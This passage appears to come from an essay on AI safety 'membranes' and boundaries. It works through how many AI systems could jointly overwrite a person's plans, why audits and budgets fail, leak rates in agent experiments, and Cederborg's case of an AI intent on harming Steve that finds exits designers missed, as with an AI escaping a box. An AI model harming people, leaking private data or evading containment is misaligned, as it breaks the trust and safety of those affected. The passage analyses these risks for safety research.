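1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87.

Measuring the systems together can detect coordinated influence but miss the influence of many systems acting independently. If the systems flip separate coins and the last overwrite stands, all 200 coins together give only 0.0036 bits of information about her next plan, less than one system causes by itself. Someone who knows every coin still doesn't know which system got through, and the coins largely cancel out. If the systems share a single coin, the joint figure is 0.70 bits. An auditor who also recorded which overwrites succeeded would find 0.99 bits for the independent systems together and 0.045 bits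 for each alone, and could fail them on either figure.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a well-known version of this problem. A thousand torturers each press a button that makes the pain of a thousand victims imperceptibly worse, and together they leave every victim in agony. A commenter on *Agent membranes and formalizing safety* imagined a billion AI systems that each release a little toxic gas and together make the planet uninhabitable.

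A shared budget would limit the combined risk, but compliance would be hard to verify. To keep the probability of any overwrite at a given step below 1%, each of the 200 systems would need a q of no more than 0.00005. Even in the best case, an auditor would have to watch one system for about 120,000 steps without a visible overwrite to be 95% confident that it complied. At one plan a day, that takes roughly 330 years. If another 200 systems arrived, each system's limit would have to halve.

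Differential privacy handles repeated use in the same way. If one published result has an ε of 0.7 and another has an ε of 0.3, the two together have an ε of at most 1. An organisation that holds the data can track this total and stop publishing when it reaches a set limit. Ada's 200 systems may belong to 200 companies, and none of them could track the total because none knows what the others are doing to her.

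Rules based on permission also have to be strict over time. In the experiments by Staab and colleagues, the models without PrivacyFlow avoided leaks on 68.1–89.5% of steps but completed only 13.0–52.9% of sequences without a leak. This is close to what independent failures would produce over an average sequence of about six steps, since 0.895⁶ is 0.51 and 0.681⁶ is 0.10. If failures are independent, an agent that avoids leaks on 90% of steps will probably leak something within seven steps.

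### Harm without a crossing

All these limits rely on the assumption that Ada is safe if infiltration is low enough. Cederborg challenges this assumption with the case of Steve, whose enemy secretly torments minds that Steve would care about. Nothing about those minds reaches Steve, so infiltration is exactly zero and even the strictest limit permits the torment.

Cederborg argues that forbidding this particular method would not be enough to protect Steve, because a person came up with it easily and a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find methods that no person could. He compares the designers to people who try to keep an AI in a box by sealing every exit they can find, when the AI may use one they missed.

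He concludes that protection has to start before the AI wants to hurt Steve. He considers an autonomous AI that takes its goals from billions of people and treats them all by the same rules. Such an AI might adopt a preference about Steve that a group of fanatics holds. Steve's boundary can't prevent this unless it includes the point at which the AI adopts preferences about him.

Extending the boundary to everything Steve cares about would be simpler, but it wouldn't work for everyone. If he and a stranger both care deeply about how an AI treats the same historical monument, their boundaries overlap and could require opposite things. Preferences about Steve are separate from preferences about the stranger, so each person can have a say over the preferences that concern them. Cederborg calls such a say necessary but far from sufficient, since an AI with no wish to hurt Steve might still do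 things to the monument that he can't bear.

The argument seems right about an AI that is looking for ways to hurt someone, and no threshold will fix that problem. But it doesn't apply to an AI that harms people through carelessness or because they are in the way, and Cederborg says that boundaries may be useful against other dangers. With the extension, an auditor would have to check whether Steve's objection could change what the AI wants, rather than count the bits that enter Steve.

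An agent can also be under threat when its infiltration is zero. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Ada is in the same position, since her infiltration stays at zero only as long as the implant's owner chooses not to use it.

### Too narrow or too wide

A commenter on *Agent membranes and formalizing safety* suspected that every boundary is either too narrow to protect people or too wide for others to respect. As an example of one that is too wide, the commenter described someone who declares the whole US state they live in to be their membrane. Nobody could hurt that person without entering the state, but nobody else could live there. The commenter concluded that no reasonably precise definition can be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety.

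Another participant objected that the commenter had not proved this claim for every possible definition. Some boundary might let through exactly the messages that do no harm. A later comment conjectured a partial proof of the dilemma. If a rule mentions only the state of the boundary and never what is inside, it very likely either lets an adversary damage the interior or restricts the person so much that the rule itself does the damage. This counting argument concerns most of the rules one could write down, but a designer needs only one that works.

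Others tried to avoid the problem by using more than one boundary. Someone suggested that a person's boundary has several dimensions, some of which extend over the things they care about, so killing Ada's family would violate her boundary. In reply, a participant treated the family itself as an agent with a shared boundary, along with friendships, companies and cities, and wanted to combine all of these in a weighted sum that gives individual people most of the weight.

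With weights, a designer could set a strict limit for Ada's brain and a generous one for her garden, instead of choosing a single boundary that is too narrow or too wide. The designer would still need a way to set the weights, and the participant hoped to derive them from information theory without naming human beings in the rule. When asked why the rule shouldn't simply name humans, the participant asked how such a rule would treat dogs, or people outside the protected group.
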